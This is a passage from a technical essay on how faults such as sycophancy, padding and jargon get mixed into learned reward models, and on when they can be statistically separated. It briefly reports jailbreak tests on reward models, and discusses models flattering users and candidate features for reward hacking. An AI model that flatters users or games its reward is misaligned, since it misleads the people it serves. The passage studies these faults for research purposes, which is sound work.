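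Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, this example assumes that each judge follows their own ranking without error. If the judges chose with Bradley-Terry noise, H would lose enough votes for M to rank first when h rose from 2 to 10. Above 10, the harmlessness judges would reject H practically every time, so harms of 10 and 1,000 would produce practically the same choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order does match the order of average values when hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. This is implausible for faults, because whether a judge looks for harm changes the verdict on harmful responses far more than on harmless ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the order of average values in general from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

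Their experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic in which people were asked to choose the more helpful and honest response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the combined model's scores matched people's judgments of helpfulness 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5%, no better than guessing, for the harmlessness model.

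Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that output a distribution of scores for each response, and measured the share of total variation that lay between responses rather than within these distributions. In one version this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture, so the effect of mixing was detectable without labels for the two criteria. But an analyst with only the mixture would have nothing to compare 0.53 with. Ranking responses by the low end of their distributions cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in their best version, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. This made the reward model more cautious where the two criteria clashed, though it still had no separate scores for them. A developer who knows which instruction each judge received can train a separate model for each criterion.

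### Orders that nobody holds

Pooling can also produce a preference that no group of judges has. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with summaries of three lengths. One group of readers values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second group of the same size has the reverse values, and a third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and medium ones only 1. The Borda count still puts medium first, because it is rarely anyone's last choice. Someone inspecting the fitted reward would conclude that readers like medium-length summaries.

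The fitted order also depends on how often the judges saw each response. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, with two groups and three responses, raising the third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two. To check how common this is, they simulated comparisons from the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking in 306 of the questions and the winner in 136. Two developers could therefore hire the same judges, collect unlimited data and reach different conclusions about whether people reward a given fault, only because their models wrote different mixes of responses.

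Sometimes no set of scores fits the pairwise choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Three equal groups of judges produce this pattern if their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each majority has log-odds of log 2, about 0.69, so the three add up to 2.08 around the cycle, whereas differences between scores must add up to zero. The best a reward model can do is give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

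The same sum can expose hidden context when there is no cycle. H beats M 60% of the time, and M beats S 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, H should then beat S 69% of the time, but it wins only 60%. With enough votes on all three pairs, a developer can tell that the choices did not come from one standard with Bradley-Terry noise. The developer can't tell from the mismatch alone what produced them, and a different kind of noise could also cause it.

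A larger network doesn't necessarily help either. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part comes from responses that the network's internal description doesn't distinguish, and a richer description reduces it. The other comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce, and a richer description can increase it by exposing more of them. In their tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for a description of intermediate size.

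### Three meanings of an even split

An even split between two responses has at least three possible explanations. Every judge may be torn and choose at random. Half may firmly prefer one response and half the other. Or the judges may have no preference and pick only because the form requires a choice. A developer would want to average away the noise in the first case and might train separate models in the second. In the third, the votes contain no preference to learn.

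Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't tell these situations apart. They describe a question by three numbers. The first, μ, is the margin between the two responses, from −1 to 1. The second, τ, measures lasting disagreement as the variance between judges in how they lean. The third, α, is the share of answers in which the judge has no preference. The votes determine μ and nothing else, except that

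α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

At an even split, τ and α can each be anything from 0 to 1, as long as they add up to no more than 1. The range narrows only slowly as the majority grows. If one response gets 60% of the votes, up to 80% of the answers could still come from judges with no preference. If it gets 90%, the limit is 20%.

Asking the same judge the same question twice shows how much of the disagreement between judges is lasting. Two different judges disagree half the time, whether judges are torn, indifferent or firmly split between the two sides. A judge who is asked again changes their answer half the time if torn or indifferent, and never if firmly on one side. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between these two rates always equals τ/2. An option to abstain then separates torn judges from indifferent ones, because only the indifferent use it.

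Both remedies rest on assumptions about the judges. Judges have to decide afresh the second time, because one who remembers an arbitrary choice and repeats it will appear to have a firm opinion. The proof also assumes that indifferent judges choose either response equally often when forced to choose. If they tend to pick the longer one, they will appear to prefer length when they don't, and Saravanan and colleagues note that an unknown bias of this kind makes forced choices even less informative.

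Suppose τ and α each lie at least 0.2 from the cut-off at which the developer would act differently, and the developer accepts a 5% risk of error. For a single question, the guarantee then holds with about 15,300 anonymous votes, 3,800 repeated pairs and 240 answers with the option to abstain, though fewer may be enough. In simulations, 512 anonymous votes and at most 64 of each other kind per question were enough to choose the right action reliably. However, the simulated judges obeyed the model exactly, and the method has not been tested on real judges.

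Shirali and colleagues need only pairs of comparisons made by the same person, which may concern different prompts. They train a model to predict both answers together and use it to estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies across people. A developer who has kept a record of who made each comparison already has such pairs.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of repeats, there are two populations of judges whose answers look exactly alike but whose average values rank the two responses in opposite orders. The developer can therefore learn from repeats that judges persistently disagree and still not know which response is better on average.

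### Choosing from three

Suppose two of three responses are padded and the third is concise. If people who like one padded response also tend to like the other, they probably care about something the two have in common. This correlation is evidence about people's reasons, but pairwise choices may not show it at all.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies this question with the correlated probit model. In this model, each person's values for the responses are drawn from a joint normal distribution, and the person picks the response with the highest value. The paper proves that for three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise choice probabilities. In the clearest case, all means are zero, so the difference between any two values is symmetric around zero and every pair splits 50–50,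 whatever the correlations are.

A choice of the best of three does depend on the correlations between the responses' values. Suppose all three values have a variance of 1 and the concise answer's value is independent of the other two. If the two padded answers' values are independent of each other, each response wins a third of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.8, the concise answer wins 43% of the time, because the padded answers appeal to the same people and split their votes. If the correlation is −0.8, the concise answer wins only 27% of the time.

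Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the means and covariances, apart from the overall level and scale. Best-of-three and pairwise choices together give the probability of each of the six rankings of three responses. The pairwise probabilities determine the mean of the difference between two responses relative to its spread. The probability that two differences are both negative rises with the correlation between them, so the ranking probabilities determine that correlation. For any three responses, this gives the means and covariances of the differences up to a scale, and triples that share a pair can then be put on the same scale.

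The amount of data they need grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, which they show is close to the best possible. But their guarantee also includes a factor of the rarest ranking's probability raised to the power −24. If that ranking occurs a tenth of the time, the factor is 10²⁴, so the guarantee shows the problem is solvable in principle but doesn't give a usable sample size.

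The method did better than that in practice. The researchers simulated people whose preferences had zero means and strong correlations, gave each model a person's ranking of four items, and used it to predict that person's choice between two others. The model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, and the one trained on pairs 50%. Training on pairs also produced correlations that did not exist, and the resulting model's answers could depend on the random starting values. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, best-of-three training beat pairwise training of the same model, usually by two to four percentage points. Best-of-three training barely improved on a model with no correlations, since general popularity explains most choices in those datasets.

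Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a similar conclusion for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with weights that differ from person to person. Suppose half the judges give length a weight of 2 per hundred words and the other half a weight of −2. Any two answers that differ only in length then split the votes 50–50, as they would if nobody cared about length. When the judges choose among three answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, each answer would win a third of the time if nobody cared about length, but with the divided judges the shortest and longest win 44% each and the middle one 12%.

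A 2012 theorem from economics can be used to show that choices among three or more responses identify the whole distribution of weights, even if each person chooses only once. This requires that the features vary freely enough, that the weights are independent of which responses a person sees, and that the distribution does not have extremely heavy tails. Many varied choices between two responses would also be enough if they came from the same person, but the number of choices has to grow with the number of features.

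To test this, they simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated user make one choice. Their method sorts users into groups and trains a language model for each group. With choices between two options, the models predicted the preferences of the opposite personalities with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. With choices among three, both figures rose to 58.4%. Models trained on plentiful data from the true groups reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three options than with two (63.4% against 65.1%). A choice among three options removes the obstacle in principle, but most of the practical difficulty remains.

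### Two absolute ratings

A judge can also rate a response on its own. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that the value of each response has a normal distribution across judges, with its own mean r and standard deviation s. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number changes no choice. The researchers add two thresholds, t1 and t2, which they call anchors. These could stand for "acceptable" and "good". If a share p1 of judges puts the response above the lower threshold and a share p2 above the higher one, and z1 and z2 are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to those shares, then

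s = (t2 − t1) / (z1 − z2) and r = t1 + s × z1

Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1. If 84% of judges call response A acceptable and 50% call it good, then z1 is about 1 and z2 is 0, so A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 69% call response B acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2. A direct vote between A and B would split evenly and would not show that B is more divisive. If judges apply the same thresholds to every prompt, the ratings also remove the arbitrary constant c(x).

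The anchors are only as unbiased as their source. In Fang and colleagues' tests on real data, other reward models and language-model judges provided the ratings. If these raters score padded responses higher, the new scale will too. The formula for comparisons also treats the values of two responses as independent, so anchors don't show whether the same people like both.

### From groups of judges to faults

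Each form of feedback answers a different question about the judges:

| Feedback | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous choice between two | How often each response wins | Why the votes split |
| Same question twice to one judge | How much disagreement lasts | Who has no preference, and which response is better on average |
| Option to abstain | The share with no preference | Whether the remaining disagreement lasts |
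| Best of three | Which values rise and fall together across judges | What the responses have in common |
| Two absolute ratings | Mean and spread for each response | Whether the same judges like both responses |

A developer who can separate groups of judges may still be unable to separate the faults those groups share. Suppose the developer recovers the rewards of two groups exactly. The first group's reward is the one from the running example, 2q + s + 0.5L, where q is correctness, s is sycophancy and L is length. The second group's reward is 2q + s, because its members don't care about length. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the reward for length. But both groups like flattery equally, so sycophancy cancels in the subtraction and stays mixed with correctness in 2q + s. No amount of data about disagreement will expose a weakness that all judges share, because that weakness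 doesn't cause them to disagree.

Groups can also differ in several ways at once. If the second group's reward were 2q, the difference would be s + 0.5L, which combines two faults but looks like a single preference. Differences between annotators can help identify the factors they value, but only under further conditions. The theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues use would separate the two faults because it recovers each group's weight on every feature. It requires a list of the features and a measured value of each for every response.

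## If the faults can be named and measured, when can their effects be told apart?

A developer who has listed the faults and measured each one in every response no longer has to discover hidden factors. They can regress the reward score on the measurements to get a weight for each fault. But the regression can separate the effects of two faults only if some responses contain one without the other.

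### The best linear fit

Call the measured features φ1 to φK. Lamparth and colleagues define the *linear reliance* of a reward on these features as the weights g for which g1φ1 + … + gKφK comes closest to the score, in average squared error over the audit distribution. The solution is

g = G⁻¹ × (average of φr), where G has the entries G_ij = average of φ_iφ_j

G is the Gram matrix of the features. The formula works only if G has an inverse, so Lamparth and colleagues assume that G is *positive definite*. This formalises the condition that no feature may be a combination of the others. If one were, some weighted sum of the features would be zero on every response, and the analyst could add any multiple of it to the fit without changing any predicted score. As before, subtracting each prompt's average first keeps the constant c(x) out of the weights.

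Suppose a developer knows that the weight on correctness in the running example is 2, but doesn't know the weight b on sycophancy (s) or the weight c on length (L, in hundreds of words). For each prompt, the candid answers all have the same length, and every sycophantic answer is exactly 200 words longer. A sycophantic answer then scores b + 2c more than an equally correct candid one. The data determine that b + 2c = 2, but nothing else about b and c. If half the answers are sycophantic, the Gram matrix of the centred features has 0.25 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 in the other two entries. Its determinant is 0.25 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so it has no inverse.

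Three of the possible pairs of weights make the same prediction for every choice in the data, but not for a comparison that the data lack:

| Weight on s | Weight on L | Sycophantic answer wins when 200 words longer | Sycophantic answer wins at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 88% | 50% |

Some of these overlaps come from the features themselves. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of length and exclamation marks. A very short response has no room for many exclamation marks, so nobody can vary their number freely while holding length fixed. Headers and bullet points have the same limit, but a yes-or-no feature such as sycophancy does not.

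### Faults that usually occur together

If even a few sycophantic answers are short, the Gram matrix has an inverse and unlimited data would determine both weights. With limited data, the estimates may still be poor. In an ordinary regression on two features with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. The factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, about 5 at 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. A developer who would need 1,000 responses with unrelated features therefore needs about 5,300 at 0.9 and 50,000 at 0.99. (A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so the noise here is whatever else in the responses moves the score.)

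The errors in the two weights also tend to cancel, because if the estimate for sycophancy is too high, the estimate for length is probably too low. At a correlation of 0.99, with both features on a standard scale, the standard error of the difference between the weights is 14 times that of their sum. So the regression can predict scores very well on similar data and still be nearly useless for deciding which fault is responsible.

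*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* contains a mild example of this. Its regression on 23 features, which GPT-4 had measured in 15,000 pairs of responses, predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Two of the features were agreement with views the user stated and agreement with views the user only implied. Their estimated effects had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair, so the paper reports only their combined effect.

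With more than two features, ρ² becomes the share of one feature's variance that all the others together can predict. Even if every pair of features is only weakly correlated, the other features together may predict 90% of the variance in sycophancy, which would make the variance of its estimated weight ten times larger.

How much length and sycophancy overlap in practice depends on the responses. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other Reddit users had found the poster to be at fault, and a language model judged whether each response endorsed the poster's conduct. Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters (about 20 words) shorter after controls for model and prompt, with a 95% interval from 108.9 to 140.0. Telling people they were wrong may take more words, but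 the data are observational and don't establish the reason.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found the opposite sign. Across 1,200 responses, length and sycophancy had a rank correlation of 0.178. The correlation was 0.548 for prompts that appealed to authority and −0.163 for prompts that sought praise, where the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive. The audit could not determine whether long answers were more sycophantic or the language models that graded them just gave them higher sycophancy scores. In the second case, the scores would partly measure length, and no regression on them could separate the two cleanly.

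Correlations of this size do not by themselves make the effects much harder to separate. Even a correlation of 0.548 would raise the variance of the estimated effects by only about 40%. For these two faults, features missing from the regression are a bigger problem for a developer with a few thousand varied responses.

### Faults missing from the list

Suppose the reward is still 2q + s + 0.5L, correctness is unrelated to the other two features, and the analyst forgets to include length. The regression then gives sycophancy the weight

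1 + 0.5 × (average extra length of a sycophantic answer, in hundreds of words)

The estimated weight is 1.5 if sycophantic answers are 100 words longer on average, and 0.9 if they are 20 words shorter, as in the Reddit data. Collecting more responses would not correct either estimate.

The Reddit study contains a real case. Besides the endorsement label, it has a verdict on each post, which the researchers who collected the data had asked the model for separately. In a regression of response length on the verdict alone, responses from models that sided with the post's author were 15 characters shorter, but the difference was not reliable. When Lamparth and colleagues included both labels, the same verdict was associated with responses 16.7 characters longer, with an interval from 1.0 to 32.5. The two labels agree on 72.1% of responses, so the verdict's coefficient in the first regression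 had included part of the association between endorsement and shorter responses.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) shows the same effect on people's choices. LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers, and added style features to the Bradley-Terry regression behind its rankings. Adding length to the regression reduced the weight on lists from 0.111 to 0.031 and the weight on bold text from 0.056 to 0.019. Most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for long answers, which tend to contain lists. The weight on length may in turn partly reflect quality, which was not among the features. LMSYS points out that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and emotional tone to the same regression, with a similar caveat that a positive tone may go with better answers.

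Adding everything to the regression doesn't solve the problem. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) studies how to estimate the effect of one property of a text apart from the rest of the text. The estimate requires *overlap*, meaning that the property must have some chance of being present and some chance of being absent, whatever the rest of the text is like. A language model's internal representation of the rest omits less that matters than a short description, such as counts of a few kinds of words, but it may predict the property so well that hardly any comparable texts with and without the property remain.

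Their bound on the error contains both problems:

(error from omissions)² ≤ σ² × ν² × C_Y² × C_D²

Here σ² is the average squared error in predicting the outcome, and ν² measures how unevenly the property is spread over different kinds of text. The analyst has to choose C_Y and C_D, which represent how much the omitted material would help predict the outcome and the property, respectively. If half the answers are sycophantic and the rest of the text doesn't help identify them, ν² is 4. If the rest of the text identifies them 95% of the time, ν² is about 21, which is 5.3 times as large, the same factor as for a correlation of 0.9. Dividing the estimated effect by σν gives what Lin and colleagues call its robustness value, which is how large C_Y × C_D must be before the true effect could have the opposite sign. A developer can use this value to judge how important the omitted material would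 have to be, but not whether anything that important is missing.

A single name on the list can also cover several properties. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) graded 175 responses, written at seven levels of sycophancy, on separate scales from 0 to 4. Overt flattery and positive sentiment rose by about 0.83 points per level, while conformity to the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15. A regression on such responses would produce a weight for "sycophancy" that mostly reflects compliments, so a developer worried about agreement with false beliefs would learn little from it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for narrower features. It identified six specific candidates for reward hacking from 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, and it describes them as more useful for targeted edits than broad attributes like length or confidence.

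### Writing the missing comparisons

A developer who can edit responses doesn't have to wait for a short sycophantic answer to turn up. They can write one, pair it with a candid answer of the same length and compare the scores. In a perfect *counterfactual pair*, the two responses differ in one chosen property and nothing else, so the difference in score is the effect of that property on that response. Everything the edit leaves alone cancels, including properties missing from the list. (Matched pairs can also help to find factors that nobody has measured, though only under further assumptions.)

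Real edits can change more than they are meant to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model on film reviews, using GPT-4o to change whether a review began with a vowel, which should have no effect on the score. They had added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked. One such review scored −7.6 before the edit and −5.6 after it, so a direct comparison would suggest that the opening vowel lowered the score by 2 points.

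The remedy is to rewrite the review again and compare the two rewritten versions. GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the typos stayed corrected, and the score remained at −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Across the whole set, the simpler estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that their method gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the score must add to the effects of everything else. Typo correction fits the first assumption, because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it edits. Changes in length may not fit it when the edit targets sycophancy. Suppose a rewriter adds 40 words whenever it adds flattery and cuts 40 words whenever it removes flattery. In the running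 example, both edits change the score by 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the second rewrite does not remove the extra 0.2 due to length.

Whether the 0.2 is an error depends on what the developer wants to measure. Praise takes words, so a developer who wants to know how adding praise would change the reward should include the effect of those words. A developer who wants the effect of praise at equal length must cut 40 words from the rest of the answer, and then the answers with and without praise may also differ in content.

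On several leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

### Five faults, edited one at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They took 100 questions for each feature, had GPT-4o answer each one, and then had it produce one version of the answer with more of the feature and one with less. Four public reward models scored both versions, three commercial language models chose between them, and three people judged each pair. They measured how often a model picked the version with more of the feature (its *skew*) and how often its choice differed from the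 majority of the people (its *miscalibration*).

The reward models picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people picked it in 33.7%. The models picked the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%, so a reward model can overrate jargon even when it chooses it less than half the time. The reward models picked the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked structure about as much, and the models disagreed with the human majority in only 12.6% of pairs. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not a fault in itself. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs.

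Sycophancy shows why the experiment needed both measures. The reward models chose the sycophantic version only slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. Guessing would have produced 50% disagreement, since people chose the sycophantic version about half the time. The commercial models had a more obvious fault, choosing the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time.

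Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes. On pairs with a clear majority, the average share of judges on the winning side was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The sycophancy result may also include some effect of length, because the instructions to GPT-4o asked for versions of roughly equal length only for vagueness. Skew counts only which version scored higher, but training depends on the size of the gap.

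Bharadwaj and colleagues also searched the reward models' training data for the source of the preferences. When only one of two responses used a list, labellers had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, they had done so 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. These results are consistent with the reward models having exaggerated slight patterns in the data.

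The researchers then retrained the reward models on new pairs in which the rejected response had gained the fault. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement was clear for vagueness (22.7 points, with a 95% interval from 9.4 to 36.0) and for jargon (17.0 points). For length it was 3.4 points, with an interval that included zero. Miscalibration rose slightly for sycophancy and structure, also within the margin of error. It is therefore easier to measure a fault with edited pairs than to correct it with them. It is a separate question what happens to a policy when a developer subtracts a measured effect from its reward.

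### When one fault pays only alongside another

Each of those tests changed one feature at a time. Suppose a developer writes four versions of an answer and finds these scores, relative to the short candid one:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0 | 1 |
| Flattering | 0 | 2 |

Flattery adds 0 to the reward for a short answer and 1 to the reward for a long one. Length adds 1 to the reward for a candid answer and 2 to the reward for a flattering one. This is an *interaction*, and its size is 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. The rewards in the table can't be written as a flattery term plus a length term, because flattery would then add the same amount to short and long answers.

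The developer already knows every score, so more data won't help divide the 2 points that the long flattering answer earns. If the developer adds flattery first and length second, flattery gets 0 and length gets 2. In the other order, each gets 1. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out joint gains, averages over the orders and gives flattery 0.5 and length 1.5. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the reward model makes it the correct one.

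Adding the product of the two features to the regression reproduces the table exactly, but the weight on flattery still depends on how the analyst codes length. It is 0 if a long answer is coded as 1 and a short one as 0, and 1 if the codes are reversed. The number of pairwise products also grows quickly, reaching 253 for 23 features.

A regression without the product term divides the joint effect between flattery and length according to the mix of answers. If flattery is equally common in short and long answers, its weight equals the share of answers that are long, so it is 0.1 when 10% are long and 0.9 when 90% are. An average over counterfactual pairs also depends on the mix. Suppose 90% of flattering answers and 10% of candid ones are long. Removing flattery from the flattering answers then lowers their scores by 0.9 on average, while adding it to the candid ones raises theirs by 0.1.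 Reber and colleagues therefore define separate effects for responses that have a property and responses that lack it, and warn that the two can differ substantially.

People's judgements show interactions, at least between features of the response and the prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) fitted people's ratings of AI responses to features of the responses. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. That figure rose by 1.68 in conversations about controversial topics, and by 1.38 for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. In Arena's votes, answers with a very negative tone beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask the chatbot to insult them.

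Weights can change sign from one set of votes to another. *GeoArena* (2025) ran the same kind of regression as LMSYS on votes about how well AI models reason about geography from images. Both found a positive weight for length. LMSYS also found positive weights for headers and bold text, but *GeoArena* found negative weights for headers and bold or italic text. The voters, tasks and other features all differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference reversed the signs.

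Weights like these depend on both the reward model and the set of responses, and training changes the responses. Suppose one answer in ten is long in the audit, but nine in ten are long once the policy has trained on the reward. The weight on flattery in the table above can then rise from 0.1 to 0.9 with no change to the reward model.

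## What extra information makes the parts identifiable?

Regression and edited pairs both start from a list of named faults. A developer without such a list has to discover the faults as hidden factors, which the impossibility theorem rules out if responses are the only evidence. But developers often know more about a response than its text, such as which instructions the chatbot had when it wrote the response or which earlier answer it was revising. Several theorems show that such information can identify hidden factors, and researchers have since proved versions for reward models.

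### Circumstances that shift the faults

A developer could run one chatbot under several system prompts, some that make it flatter more and some that make it ramble. The system prompt changes the distribution of flattery across many responses, but it doesn't measure the flattery in any single one. A record of which prompt was used for each response is an *auxiliary variable*, usually written u.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, prove that an auxiliary variable can identify hidden factors even when an unknown nonlinear function turns the factors into observations. The function must be smooth and invertible, and must not itself change with u. Among observations with the same u, the factors must also be independent:

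log p(z | u) = log p(z1 | u) + … + log p(zn | u)

This assumption is weaker than independence across the whole collection. Suppose half the system prompts raise both padding and sycophancy by two standard deviations. The two faults then have a correlation of 0.5 overall, but the assumption can still hold. It fails if sycophancy itself adds padding, because the two then rise together under every system prompt.

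The auxiliary variable u also has to shift the factors in enough different ways. With n factors, the theorem needs 2n + 1 suitable values of u. The proof shows that if an alternative description of the factors fits the observations at every value, certain weighted sums of 2n quantities (the slope and curvature of each factor's log-density) must be the same at all of them. If the 2n + 1 values change those quantities in 2n linearly independent ways, every weight must be zero. Each coordinate of the description then depends on only one true factor, so the factors are identified up to their order and a change of scale for each.

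Most preference datasets were not collected to make the parts identifiable. Using the name of the model that wrote each response as the auxiliary variable may violate the assumption that the function from factors to text stays fixed, because two models may flatter in different words as well as in different amounts. Using several system prompts with a single model comes closer to satisfying this assumption.

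Response length and reward scores are unsuitable as the auxiliary variable u, although length is the easiest thing to record. Both are computed from the response, and Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against computing u from the observation itself. For example, if every answer has a core of 100 words and the rest is padding or praise, then among 200-word answers each extra word of padding means one less word of praise, so fixing the length makes the two faults dependent.

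*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to noisy observations and to data with more measurements than factors. In a simulation with five factors and 40 values of u, its method's estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while three methods that ignored u did not recover them well. The published paper also claimed a guarantee for discrete observations, but the researchers later withdrew it after finding an error in the proof. Text is discrete, so anyone using the theorem must apply it to something continuous, such as a reward model's hidden state, and hope that the hidden state preserves all the factors.

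### Pairs that share some factors

Pairs of responses that agree in some respects also provide information. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studies pairs of observations that share some hidden factors and differ in the rest, like two nearby frames of a video. Its theorem requires the analyst to know how many factors changed, but not which ones.

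The 45-degree turn from the impossibility result shows why this helps. If two answers differ only in padding, they differ in only one true factor but in both of the turned coordinates. An analyst who knows that only one factor changed can therefore reject the turned description.

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that the same number of them changes in every pair, and that a smooth, invertible function produces the observations. The changes must also vary enough that every factor has some chance of being singled out. Suppose the factors are correctness, padding and sycophancy, and one changes in each pair. If padding changes in one pair and sycophancy changes in another, correctness is the only factor unchanged in both, which singles it out. Under these assumptions, each factor can be recovered separately, up to order and scale.

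Most preference data compares two answers sampled separately for the same prompt. These pairs are poorly suited to separating faults because the two answers probably differ in every fault to some degree. A developer would do better to have a language model revise one answer in one or two respects. But if the model always cuts padding and praise together, the resulting pairs will not separate those two faults.

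In practice, Locatello and colleagues also dropped the requirement to know how many factors had changed. For each pair, their method compares the two codes coordinate by coordinate and treats a coordinate as shared if it changes by less than the midpoint between the largest and smallest changes. They trained more than 15,000 models on five image datasets and found that the factors separated reliably. They could also pick out the good runs without labels. Needing labels for this had been the main obstacle in the earlier experiment with unpaired images.

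### Asking which answer flatters more

If the developer can name one fault, judges can compare answers on that fault alone. Judging which answer flatters more is easier than rating flattery on a scale, and it gives different information from judging which answer is better. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) works out what such rankings can guarantee. It also considers direct labels for some of the factors, and pairs known to share a particular factor.

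Disentanglement can be divided into two properties, and a learned coordinate needs both to separate flattery from everything else. The coordinate is *consistent* with flattery if holding it fixed also keeps flattery fixed, even when the other coordinates change. It is *restricted* to flattery if changing it changes nothing about the response except flattery.

Rankings, labels and pairs that share the factor all guarantee consistency, provided that the learned model reproduces the distribution of the data exactly. None of them guarantees restrictiveness. To see why this matters, take the part of the running reward that comes from faults, s + 0.5L, and let s now measure the degree of flattery. A model could learn the coordinates

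z1 = s and z2 = L − s

The first coordinate, z1, ranks every pair of answers correctly by flattery. But L = z1 + z2, so raising z1 while z2 stays fixed makes an answer both more flattering and longer. In these coordinates the reward is 1.5z1 + 0.5z2, which overstates the weight on flattery by half. If the developer deletes the z1 term, the remaining reward is 0.5L − 0.5s, which gives flattery a negative weight instead of zero.

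The missing guarantee, that some coordinate is restricted to flattery, comes from edited pairs in which only flattery changes. Rankings ensure that the coordinate is consistent, so the two kinds of data together separate flattery from the rest. Shu and colleagues also prove that all the factors are fully separated if every factor has a consistent coordinate, or if every factor has a restricted one. A developer who can list every factor could therefore use rankings alone, with one question per factor. But the list would have to include whatever else varies between answers, such as topic and tone.

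In 864 models trained on images of simple shapes, consistency and restrictiveness usually occurred together, even though each model's training targeted only one of them. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the models' built-in tendencies but do not explain why it happens. In a collection of models trained without labels, they also found some that had one property and largely lacked the other. A ranking question may therefore give more than the theorem guarantees, but a developer who plans to delete a coordinate from a reward should test for restrictiveness first.

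The theorem also assumes that the rankings contain no errors. If judges mistake a warm tone for flattery, the learned coordinate will reflect that mistake.

### A stand-in for the fault

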